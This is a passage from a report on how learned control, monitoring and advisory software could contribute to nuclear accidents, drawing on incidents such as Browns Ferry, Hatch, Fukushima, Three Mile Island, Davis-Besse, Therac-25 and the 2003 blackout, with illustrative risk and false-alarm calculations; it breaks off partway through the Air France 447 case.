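The owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting Unit 3, and did the same at Unit 2. It later installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching them. NRC chairman Dale Klein (NRC, 2007) told members of Congress that nobody had conclusively identified the source of the traffic, but that the evidence ruled out a cyberattack. He also said that operators had shut the reactor down from 40 per cent power and that all the safety systems had worked.

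The ordinary control systems failed at Browns Ferry, but the operators, the scram and the safety equipment worked. US rules require safety equipment to be separate from control systems. Without that separation, the same network fault might also have affected the backup cooling.

Learned control could make this kind of fault more likely even if the trained model made no mistakes. A supervisor that coordinates many pumps and valves needs frequent readings from all of them, and so does a digital twin. If either gets these readings over the network that carries commands to the pumps and valves, it adds traffic and gives the equipment one more thing to depend on in common. A one-way link like the one at Purdue would stop outside software from sending commands to the plant's controls, but it would not prevent a fault on the plant's own network.

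### Hatch 2

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. Unit 2 then shut down for 48 hours (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*).

According to Krebs, the update was meant to keep the data on the two systems the same. When the office computer restarted, it also reset data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the plant's cooling water and shut the reactor down. The engineer had not known that restarting the office computer would reset the control system's data.

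The water was still there, so the shutdown was unnecessary. But if the safety systems had ignored missing data, they might also have ignored a real loss of water. Staff thought of the connection as a way to monitor the plant, but it had allowed an office computer to change what the plant's systems recorded. Before connecting a learned system meant only to read data, engineers would need to confirm that it cannot write data, including when it restarts or receives an update.

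### Fukushima Daiichi 1

Automatic logic contributed to a much worse accident at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The logic used fixed electrical circuits rather than learned software. A tsunami started the loss of cooling, but equipment designed to move to a safe position also helped to cut off cooling.

Unit 1 was a boiling water reactor with two isolation condensers, which could cool it after a shutdown without pumps. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of water, condenses, and runs back to the reactor by gravity. According to the American Nuclear Society, opening the valves in the return line starts the flow, and someone has to refill the tanks after about eight hours.

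An earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and the reactor scrammed. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of a Japanese government inquiry, reports the shift supervisor confirmed that all the control rods had gone in. Before the tsunami, staff expected the usual procedures to bring the reactors to a cold, stable state.

The backup cooling worked at first. An IAEA timeline shows that the valves in the main steam lines closed two minutes after the earthquake because power was interrupted, which cut the reactor off from its normal cooling. Both isolation condensers started automatically at 14:52, when the reactor's pressure exceeded about 70 times atmospheric pressure, and a minute later the pressure was falling. Operators stopped both condensers at 15:03 because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed. They then controlled the pressure by turning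 just one condenser on and off.

About half an hour later, the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out both its alternating-current supply and its batteries. The valves on the isolation condensers also served to seal the reactor if a condenser pipe broke, so designers had made a loss of battery power trigger the same closing signal as a broken pipe. When the batteries failed, the logic signalled the valves to close, even though the reactor badly needed the condensers for cooling.

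*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes this arrangement as "fail-dangerous" in the circumstances. The pipe was intact and the pumps had no power, so closing the valves removed one of the few remaining ways to cool the core. If the pipe had broken, closing them would have been the safe response, because it would have stopped radioactive steam from escaping.

Investigators disagree about how far the valves closed. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that they shut almost completely and that the condensers did not work from then on. TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded that two valves inside the containment had not fully closed, although it could not tell how far open they were. The main evidence for this view, reported by Modern Power Systems, is that one condenser tank was 65 per cent full in October 2011, against a normal level of about 80 per cent, and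 inspectors found no leak. Some cooling may therefore have continued, but far too little to protect the core.

When some battery power returned that evening, indicator lights showed that two valves outside the containment were closed. Operators opened them at 18:18 and saw steam, which suggested that the condenser was working. The steam then stopped, and they closed one of the valves again at 18:25. They were concerned, among other things, that the valves inside the containment might also have shut, because they could not see those valves' positions.

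Operators had also turned the condenser off just before the tsunami, as part of normal pressure control, and they needed battery power to turn it back on. Different automatic logic might therefore not have saved the core. But one of the valves they found closed that evening normally stays open, which is good evidence that the automatic signal had closed it.

The scram worked, but cooling then failed, and the core melted within hours. The next day, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded in the upper part of the reactor building, and radioactive material escaped into the environment. The tsunami had disabled several supposedly independent safety systems because they all needed electricity.

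At both Hatch and Fukushima, equipment treated a missing signal as a sign of danger. This caused an unnecessary shutdown at Hatch, but at Fukushima it helped isolate a core that needed cooling, so the safe response to missing data depends on the state of the plant. An engineer who writes control rules has to choose a response, but a learned controller may receive a zero in place of a missing reading and treat it as a real measurement, unless its designers add a check that detects the gap before the data reach it.

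### How often digital systems fail

The most detailed international count of computer-based system failures at nuclear facilities comes from the *Computer-Based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project* (2012), published by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The agency started the project in 2005, and organisations from ten countries and territories took part in its first period. The project had collected 22 events by the end of that period in 2007, and 99 by the end of the second in 2011.

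A group from the project studied 40 of these events in detail. About 18 came from hardware failures or human error. The other 22 or so came from software failures or what the group called system issues, meaning problems in how parts of a system work together.

These figures include the failures that participants reported, but not how many systems ran without trouble or for how long, so they do not give a failure rate. The Nuclear Energy Agency says faults in safety-critical systems are typically rare, so most countries had too few to analyse by themselves. The 2012 report still described the lack of failure data as a major weakness in assessing the risk of computer-based systems.

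Weak requirements were among the most significant contributors to the failures. Software can fail because engineers specified the wrong behaviour or overlooked a connection with other equipment. A learned controller can fail in the same way if its reward or simulator leaves something out.

The Nuclear Energy Agency also recommends managing configuration data as carefully as software, because a wrong setting can make a correct program fail. The same reasoning applies to the numbers inside a trained network. Human errors were typical when staff modified software, so each round of retraining would be another chance for a mistake.

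### More trips or shared failures

A learned controller could raise the risk of core damage by causing more reactor trips, which are automatic or manual shutdowns. The added risk also depends on how often the cause of a trip disables the backup cooling. If *n* is the number of extra trips a year and *s* is the share of them that also disable backup cooling, the added frequency of core damage is

Δ*F* = *n*[(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*]

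Here *p* is the chance of core damage after an ordinary trip, and *q* is the same chance when backup cooling is unavailable. The table uses invented values of one in a million for *p* and one in a thousand for *q*.

| Extra trips a year | Share that also disable backup cooling | Added core damage events per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 per cent | 0.4 |
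| 0.2 | 1 per cent | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 per cent | 1.1 |

If the controller causes 0.2 extra trips a year and never disables backup cooling at the same time, it adds 2 core damage events per 10 million reactor-years. If it also disables backup cooling in 1 per cent of those trips, that 1 per cent adds another 20. Halving the number of trips would halve the total, but preventing the controller from disabling backup cooling would cut it by about 90 per cent.

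The invented probabilities match two thresholds that the NRC uses when it reviews events at US plants. It generally calls an event an accident precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in a thousand. An ordinary trip with all the backup equipment working usually falls below the lower threshold, so *p* may be too high. *q* could be too low at a plant where the only remaining way to cool the core depends on operators acting quickly.

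When judging proposed changes to a plant, the NRC considers an increase in core damage frequency very small if it is below one in a million per year. The controller's ordinary trips would add less than that even if there were twice as many of them, but the increase would exceed the threshold if 1 per cent of trips also disabled backup cooling.

Engineers would be slow to discover such a link from operating experience. With these values, shared failures add as much risk as ordinary trips when they occur in only one trip in a thousand. If all 94 US reactors used the controller and each had 0.2 extra trips a year, they would take about 53 years to accumulate a thousand extra trips. Engineers would instead have to look for the link in the design, by tracing which sensors, networks, power supplies and valves the controller shares with the backup cooling.

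## How can software that only monitors or advises contribute to an accident?

Learned software can contribute to an accident even if it doesn't control a rod, pump or valve. Staff use monitoring and advisory tools to decide what to repair, when to shut down and how close to a limit they can run the plant. A tool may miss a fault that nobody else is looking for, or raise so many false alarms that staff stop responding to them. It may recommend changes that gradually reduce the safety margin, or introduce an error into an analysis that engineers later rely on. In all these cases people decide whether to act on the output, so the risk depends largely on how often they notice that it is wrong.

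### Faults that go unnoticed

Many plant monitors learn how sensor readings normally relate to each other. Such a monitor might predict the temperature of a pump bearing from the pump's speed and load, then raise an alarm when the measured temperature is well above the prediction. This can reveal wear long before the temperature reaches a fixed alarm limit. But if the bearing was already worn when engineers collected the training data, the monitor will treat the wear as normal.

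Retraining can hide a slow fault in the same way. Suppose a monitor is retrained every month and raises an alarm only when a leak is 25 per cent above the previous month's level. A leak that grows by 10 per cent a month would roughly triple in a year without setting off the alarm. A monitor that kept the original level as its reference would raise the alarm in the third month, but it would also raise more false alarms as the plant aged in harmless ways, which is a good reason to retrain monitors.

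A missed fault matters most if the plant has dropped another check. Suppose technicians on their rounds find 80 per cent of leaks in time, and a new monitor detects 95 per cent. If the two methods miss leaks independently, together they miss one leak in a hundred. If the plant then cancels the rounds, it misses five in a hundred. That is still fewer than the twenty it missed before it had the monitor, but the five may all be in places without sensors, where they will continue until something else reveals them.

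### When most alarms are false

Real faults are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault. The detector raises an alarm for 99 per cent of faulty readings, but also for 1 per cent of healthy ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

P(fault | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

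or about one in a hundred. The detector will almost certainly catch the one real fault, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms over the other 9,999 readings.

At one reading a minute, 10,000 readings take about a week. Operators would get a false alarm roughly every hour and 40 minutes, and if each took 15 minutes to check, the checks would take 25 hours a week. An operator who assumed that every alarm was false would be right about 99 times in 100. If operators checked only one alarm in four, with no way to tell beforehand which was real, their chance of acting on the real fault would drop to about 25 per cent, even though the detector would still catch 99 per cent of faults.

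Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, because nearly all the alarms come from healthy readings. Engineers could instead raise the threshold for an alarm, or wait for two alarms in a row before alerting anyone. The table compares these options, assuming that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width and that errors on successive readings are independent.

| Setting | False alarms per 10,000 readings | Chance of catching the fault | Share of alarms that are real |
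|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| Higher threshold | 1 | 82% | 45% |
| Two alarms in a row | 1 | 98% | 50% |

The higher threshold misses more than one fault in six. Waiting for two alarms helps less than it appears to, because successive errors are rarely independent in a real plant. A drifting sensor or an unusual operating state can keep setting off the same false alarm for hours.

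False alarms can lead people to over-respond as well as to ignore alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on automated target recognition, found that participants looking for mines became more willing to report one when the system gave more false alarms, but those who knew its false-alarm rate hardly changed their behaviour. In a reactor, over-responding could mean unnecessary shutdowns. Telling operators how often an alarm is false is therefore a simple precaution.

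According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid that is less than roughly 70 to 75 per cent reliable may leave people worse off than no aid. The invented detector classifies 99 per cent of readings correctly, but almost all its alarms are false. When faults are this rare, a vendor's figure for overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the alarms will be.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

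On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened at Three Mile Island Unit 2 as the reactor's pressure rose, then failed to close when the pressure fell. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and coolant escaped for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

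Emergency injection started automatically and could have made up for the loss. But the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure, and the operators had been trained to avoid filling it completely. They cut injection from about 3,800 litres a minute to less than 380. The Commission concluded that if they had left the injection running as it was, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

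The control room made the mistake harder to notice. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell far behind and then jammed. Instruments displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but the Commission points out that none directly indicated that the combination meant the water was turning to steam.

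Better monitoring could clearly have helped, though much of it would not have required machine learning. A sensor could have shown the valve's position, and a short program could have compared the pressure and temperature with the boiling point of water. A machine-learning monitor might also have helped by combining weaker signs of a leak. BTW Media lists the hot drain pipe, the falling pressure and the water collecting in the containment among the evidence available at the time.

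Whether a monitor would have recognised the leak depends on its training. Designers and regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and the manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce a rising water level in the pressuriser together with falling pressure. Training data from that simulator would therefore have lacked the accident's most confusing symptom. If the valve light had been one of the monitor's inputs, and the valve had always closed on command in training, the monitor could have learned to treat the light as proof that the valve was shut.

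Bye suggests that learned software, perhaps including language models, could filter alarms during a disturbance. This would help operators, who use patterns of alarms to form an overall picture of the plant. But a filter that hid 90 of the 100 alarms could hide the one about the hot drain pipe. Bye proposes using such a tool alongside the operators' own analysis and asks whether it should suggest possible causes or give a final diagnosis. Suggesting causes is safer when the plant may be in a state that its training didn't cover.

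The Commission did not accept operator error as a sufficient explanation, partly because the industry had already had a warning. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators also interfered with the injection after the pressuriser level rose. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and staff isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memorandum urging it to send clear instructions to operators, but no new instructions followed.

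A modern search tool could have found a report of the 1977 event in seconds if someone had looked for it. The engineer's memorandum was an internal company document, so a tool shared between plants might not have included it. Even inside the company, someone would have had to turn the warning into instructions for the operators.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had a more serious problem in 2002, after warning signs had built up over years instead of minutes. On 5 March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel noticed that the nozzle had tipped over. Beside it, they found a cavity of 130 to 190 square centimetres, where acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's coolant, which it was not designed to do, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned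 Task Force Report*.

The acid came from the boron in the coolant. Water leaking through the cracked nozzle turned to steam and left boric acid behind. Industry and NRC staff knew about such deposits but expected dry crystals, which do little damage to steel. Tests on simulated nozzle leaks had shown that boric acid solution could corrode steel by about ten centimetres a year, fast enough to penetrate the lid in about 20 months. The leak could also be too small for the plant's detection systems to measure. The NRC had these test results, but few of its staff knew about them.

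Staff had seen several signs of the leak. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, lists clogged filters in the radiation monitors, deposits on the fins of the containment's air coolers, and large deposits on the lid. In 1998, the owner, FirstEnergy, attributed the boric acid on the lid to a leaking flange. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the same misdiagnosis explains why the company responded poorly when the filters, which normally needed changing once a month, needed changing far more often by June 1999. A company spokesman said some of the leakage probably did come from the flange. If so, the explanation was partly right, which may have made it easier to accept.

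A learned monitor could have been useful here because the evidence was scattered across separate maintenance jobs on the filters, air coolers and lid. By comparing the records, it could have linked all three to a leak. It might also have shown that the flange explanation did not account for how fast the filters were clogging.

But software that learned from the plant's records could have repeated the misdiagnosis, because the staff who explained away the evidence would have supplied the training data. If they had labelled earlier deposits "flange leak, low priority", a program trained to sort reports would have learned to give new deposits the same label. A monitor retrained each year would also have learned to classify frequent filter changes as normal.

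### Advice that uses up safety margin

Safety margin is the distance between a plant's operating conditions and those that would cause damage. It costs money, because a reactor running further from its limits produces less electricity or needs more maintenance. Optimisation software can find changes that reduce this cost. Many of them are sensible individually, but together they could remove too much of the margin.

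Fuel loading is a natural use for such software. Every year or two, a typical plant replaces about a third of its fuel assemblies and rearranges the rest. Engineers can't test every possible arrangement, so they search for one that gets the most energy from the fuel without making any part of the core too hot. Westinghouse presented a machine-learning tool for this task at a March 2025 symposium listed among the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The best-scoring arrangement will often lie right at a limit, and if the search uses a surrogate model, that arrangement may also score well because of the model's errors.

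Maintenance intervals affect safety less directly. Suppose a backup pump fails about once in ten years, and nobody notices until the next test. If the failure rate is λ and staff test the pump at intervals of *T*, the pump is out of action for an average fraction of the time of about

*U* ≈ λ*T* / 2

With monthly tests, a pump is out of action 0.4 per cent of the time, and with quarterly tests about 1.3 per cent. Advisory software that assessed only one pump might rate the increase as acceptable. But if the plant has two such pumps that fail independently, and staff test them at the same time, both are out of action for about λ²*T*² / 3 of the time. Tripling the interval between tests multiplies this fraction by nine, from about one part in 43,000 to one in 4,800.

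Staff would find about the same number of failed pumps each year, so software that learned only from that number would have no evidence against the longer interval. But frequent maintenance also has risks, because technicians can leave a valve in the wrong position or reassemble a part badly. The best interval depends on both effects, and good data could help find it.

Changes to operating limits can use the same margin again. Suppose, as an invented example, that a core can tolerate 8 per cent more heat for each litre of coolant flow before its hottest fuel reaches a limit. A new loading pattern makes the hottest fuel 3 per cent more powerful. A higher power limit adds 2 per cent to the heat everywhere. Less frequent cleaning lets deposits build up and cuts the flow by 2 per cent. The combined effect on the heat per litre is

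(1.03 × 1.02) / 0.98 ≈ 1.072

Each change alone would leave at least 5 per cent of margin, so reviewers could approve all three separately. Together the changes would leave less than 1 per cent, which a 1 per cent error in the surrogate model could remove. Engineers can avoid this by recalculating the margin with every earlier change included. They would need to do so more often with an optimiser, because it can propose changes much faster than people can and searches specifically for unused margin.

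### Errors in analyses that people trust

An error in a safety analysis can affect the protection system, even if no learned software is connected to that system. Engineers use such analyses to choose the temperature or pressure at which the reactor scrams. If the chosen limit is too high, the protection system will work as designed and still act too late. Keeping control separate from protection doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the limit.

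Bye points out that engineers in an office usually have more time to check advice than operators in a control room do, which makes oversight easier. But if the engineers miss a false assumption, operators may have to deal with its effects years later.

Davis-Besse shows that this can happen without AI. In 1993, plant owners concluded in reports that inspectors would find any acid damage to the lid well before it threatened safety. The NRC agreed, but its own task force later criticised it for not independently checking several key assumptions, including whether plants carried out the inspections properly. A language model could have summarised those reports accurately and still passed on the same false reassurance.

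The risk grows if a reactor's owner and its regulator use similar software in a review. The agenda of the NRC's September 2025 workshop included a talk on using AI to review power uprates, which are increases in a reactor's permitted power. If the owner's and regulator's software had similar training, both might overlook the same missing calculation. A human reviewer might find it, but only by reading beyond what the software had flagged.

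### Do people catch the mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and check it less than one should. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews the evidence for this bias and applies it to nuclear safety reviews. Stein describes how people may overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

The best measurements of how AI advice affects people's judgment come from medicine. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Stein discusses, clinicians diagnosed written cases with and without AI. An accurate model raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is little reason to assume that explanations will protect people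 from bad advice.

An experiment with radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their figure still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

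These figures don't translate directly to a control room. The radiologists worked alone from a single type of image, while a reactor crew has several people, written procedures and live instruments. But having more people may help less than expected. Stein cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. He also describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they wouldn't. Asking operators whether they would question a bad recommendation is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will.

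Safety reviews take months, so reviewers have time to think, and several people usually examine the same document. Stein argues that these conditions bring other risks. If a tool is nearly always right, reviewers may gradually stop checking its output, lose practice at doing the work themselves, and assume that a colleague has checked it. His paper synthesizes earlier research, and he acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear reviews is limited.

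He proposes that for important findings, a qualified reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. He also suggests inserting known errors to measure what share of them reviewers catch, which would be useful because real errors may be too rare to measure this. If a tool is wrong once in 100 findings and a reviewer handles 200 a year, the reviewer encounters about two errors a year, and any that the reviewer misses might never be discovered.

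### Evidence from nuclear control rooms

Nuclear studies are more encouraging, partly because they mostly test aids that work. In 1991, the Halden project tested a diagnostic system called DISKET with operators in a full reactor simulator. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that DISKET improved the quality of their diagnoses. The system used fixed rules, so the result is evidence about the value of advice more than about the value of machine learning.

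In a later experiment, 32 graduate students with backgrounds like those of new operators used an aid for identifying the right procedure in abnormal conditions. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the aid cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent and raised accuracy by 18 per cent. These gains are substantial, and refusing to use such aids could cause accidents too. But licensed operators have more experience to fall back on than students do, so they might gain less from an aid and be better at recognising bad advice.

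Researchers disagree about how increasing automation affects licensed crews. Laboratory studies had suggested that more automation improves routine performance but makes people do worse when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with licensed crews who carried out procedures with different amounts of automation in a full nuclear simulator. As automation increased, the crews' situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant) improved, and they handled failures no worse.

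Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the most important case, in which the automation itself fails. The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief equipment. In the failure trials, a valve didn't close, but the procedure system never gave a wrong step or disappeared when the crew needed it. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what those readings were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect, and the operators' ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased.

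The evidence for the trade-off is also limited. Wickens and colleagues rely on an analysis of 18 studies, and Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of those included anyone other than students. Most of the laboratory studies tested what happens when the aid fails, but not with operators, whereas the Halden-style experiment tested operating crews with an aid that kept working. The crews' results are good evidence that a working aid need not stop operators from handling a stuck valve, but they don't show whether the same crews would notice if the aid wrongly showed the valve as shut.

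*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a display meant to make such mistakes easier to notice. It can show several possible diagnoses with confidence levels, the readings behind each one, signs of faulty sensors, and the time left before a scram. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably in situations they were not trained on and are sensitive to instrument faults. The display would at least give operators a reason to doubt a single diagnosis. Cho and Lee have not tested it with operators, and the medical results on explanations suggest that they should.

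### Taking over from the software

Staff also have to catch an error in time. They isolated the stuck valve after about 20 minutes at Davis-Besse but took more than two hours at Three Mile Island, even though both crews were on site and had been running the plant themselves. A crew that had spent months watching software run the plant might need longer, because it would first have to work out what the software had been doing.

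Bye asks whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored would know how. Licensed crews already practise responding to rare accidents in simulators, which should preserve some of these skills. They would also need to practise routine tasks that the software had taken over, such as start-up or feedwater control at low power. So far, the evidence for skill loss in nuclear crews comes mostly from research in other fields.

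These problems become harder if one crew watches several remote reactors. Suppose each of ten reactors has six events a year that occupy the crew for two hours. If the events are independent, a second reactor will need attention during an event about

60 × (54 × 2 / 8,760) ≈ 0.7

times a year, or once every 16 months. A developer could reasonably plan for that by keeping extra staff on call. False alarms would be a more constant burden. Ten copies of the detector described earlier would produce about 1,000 false alarms a week, or one every ten minutes.

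The calculation is also wrong when the events have a common cause. A storm could disturb the grid at several sites, or a software update could introduce the same fault in all ten monitors. After such an update, the crew would have to deal with ten reactors at once, with the same misleading advice about each. Developers could test whether a crew can cope by giving it ten simulated reactors and making all their monitors fail in the same way.

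## What do automation accidents in other industries show?

Automation in other industries has contributed to far worse accidents than the software faults at Bruce, Browns Ferry and Hatch. The table lists six cases that resemble something a bad controller or monitor might do at a nuclear plant. Only the Tempe crash involved machine learning. In the other five, the software followed rules that engineers had written, so those cases provide evidence about how automation fits into a larger system, but little about training machine learning models.

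| Case | What the automation could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, 1985–87 | Set up and fire the beam | Six massive overdoses, at least three of them fatal |
| Milford Haven refinery, 1994 | Adjust valves and raise alarms | Explosion, 26 minor injuries |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Raise alarms | About 50 million people without electricity |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Fly the aircraft until it disconnected | 228 deaths |
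| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Push the nose down repeatedly | 346 deaths in two crashes |
| Uber test car in Tempe, 2018 | Steer, accelerate and brake | One death |

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired about 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. Without the target in the way, that current could give a patient a fatal dose. A computer program moved the target into position and controlled when the beam could fire. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, electrical and mechanical interlocks also blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong place. The manufacturer, AECL, relied on the program to do this in the Therac-25.

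According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, there was no official investigation of the Therac-25 overdoses, so the standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). According to Feitelson's lecture slides of the same title, hospitals had only 11 of the machines, and the overdoses resulted from the way the program read what operators typed. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds. Only part of the program processed the correction, which left the machine set to the X-ray current with no target in place.

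The beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they indicated that the patient had received too little. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The machine often paused for minor faults, and operators could resume treatment by pressing a single key. The operator pressed it, and the machine fired the beam again.

*The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20, an older model, contained the same software error that killed people on the Therac-25 at Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. One hospital noticed only that its Therac-20 sometimes blew fuses.

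AECL left programming errors out of its safety analysis and estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company could not reproduce the fault, but it blamed a switch, modified it, and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The Tyler overdoses happened the following year. In 1987, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as independent protection against both hardware and software faults.

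A power reactor's protection system does the same job as the Therac-20's interlocks, so a similar error in a rod controller would normally end in a scram. Therac-25 is a better analogy for equipment whose software can breach a barrier directly, like the fuelling machine that leaked coolant at Bruce. The Therac-25 accidents also show the danger of replacing old protective hardware because it seems redundant. Thirty years after the overdoses, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

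Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 accidents unusual in that they involved coding errors. They argue that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave out a condition or handle it wrongly. Weak requirements were also a leading contributor to the failures of nuclear computer systems that the Nuclear Energy Agency's project studied.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. A valve at the bottom of a distillation column stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid collected in the column while staff kept trying to run the unit. The excess went to the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A drum there filled with liquid, and a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble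 began.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, two operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that so many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose possible consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

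The false valve reading and the flood of alarms had both occurred at Three Mile Island fifteen years earlier. People in the refinery industry had presumably heard of that accident, but its lesson did not prevent this one. Slow cooling accidents in reactors can give staff hours to respond, which is often cited as an advantage, but the refinery operators worked on the wrong problems for the five hours they had.

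A learned controller that takes the valve's reported position as an input would have been misled in the same way. A much simpler check, comparing the flow into the column with the flow out, would have avoided this error. If 100 tonnes of liquid an hour flow in and 60 flow out, 40 tonnes an hour are collecting somewhere, whatever the valve indicator shows. Conventional feedwater controllers already make this comparison.

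### The 2003 blackout

Operators at Milford Haven had too many alarms, but a control room in Ohio had none when its alarm program failed nine years later. FirstEnergy, the power company that also owned Davis-Besse, used the program to alert its operators when something on the grid changed. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the program stalled without giving any sign that it had stopped, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

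A backup computer took over when the main one failed, but the stalled program was transferred along with everything else, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a very simple common-cause failure. Technicians restarted the main computer without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again. Meanwhile, three major power lines sagged into trees and shut off automatically. Staff at neighbouring companies telephoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators still trusted their own screens. Shortly after 16:05, another line shut down under the extra load, and the failure spread across eight US states and Ontario within minutes.

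The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) concluded that people could have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, but its operators didn't know they needed to.

The software's share of the blame is debatable. The task force's interim report said that the alarm failure "may have contributed significantly" (quoted by IT World Canada). The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault was in a system with four million lines of code, but that the final report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's communications, training and tree trimming. NERC, the industry's reliability body, went further in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), rejecting explanations such as a failed alarm program or a tree touching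 a line and attributing the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. NERC is right that FirstEnergy could have fixed all of these problems beforehand. But the company's operators were poorly trained on other days too, and on most of those days working alarms would have alerted them to a lost line.

A nuclear plant's monitoring software could fail just as quietly, and reducing false alarms would make the failure harder to notice. The hypothetical fault detector described earlier raised a false alarm about every hour and 40 minutes, so staff would probably wonder why a day had passed without one. After engineers cut the false alarms to one a week, the detector could stop working for two weeks without anyone becoming suspicious. A regular signal that the program is still running solves this, provided it comes from the part that does the detecting, because a computer can keep reporting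 that it is switched on after the program has stalled.

During the blackout, nine reactors in the United States also shut down automatically as the grid became unstable. Most of them lost their outside power, which is one layer of protection, and needed diesel generators to run emergency equipment. The generators worked, but a silent fault in an electricity company's software had caused all nine shutdowns and the loss of outside power.

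### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft by raising the nose so far that the wings lost lift.

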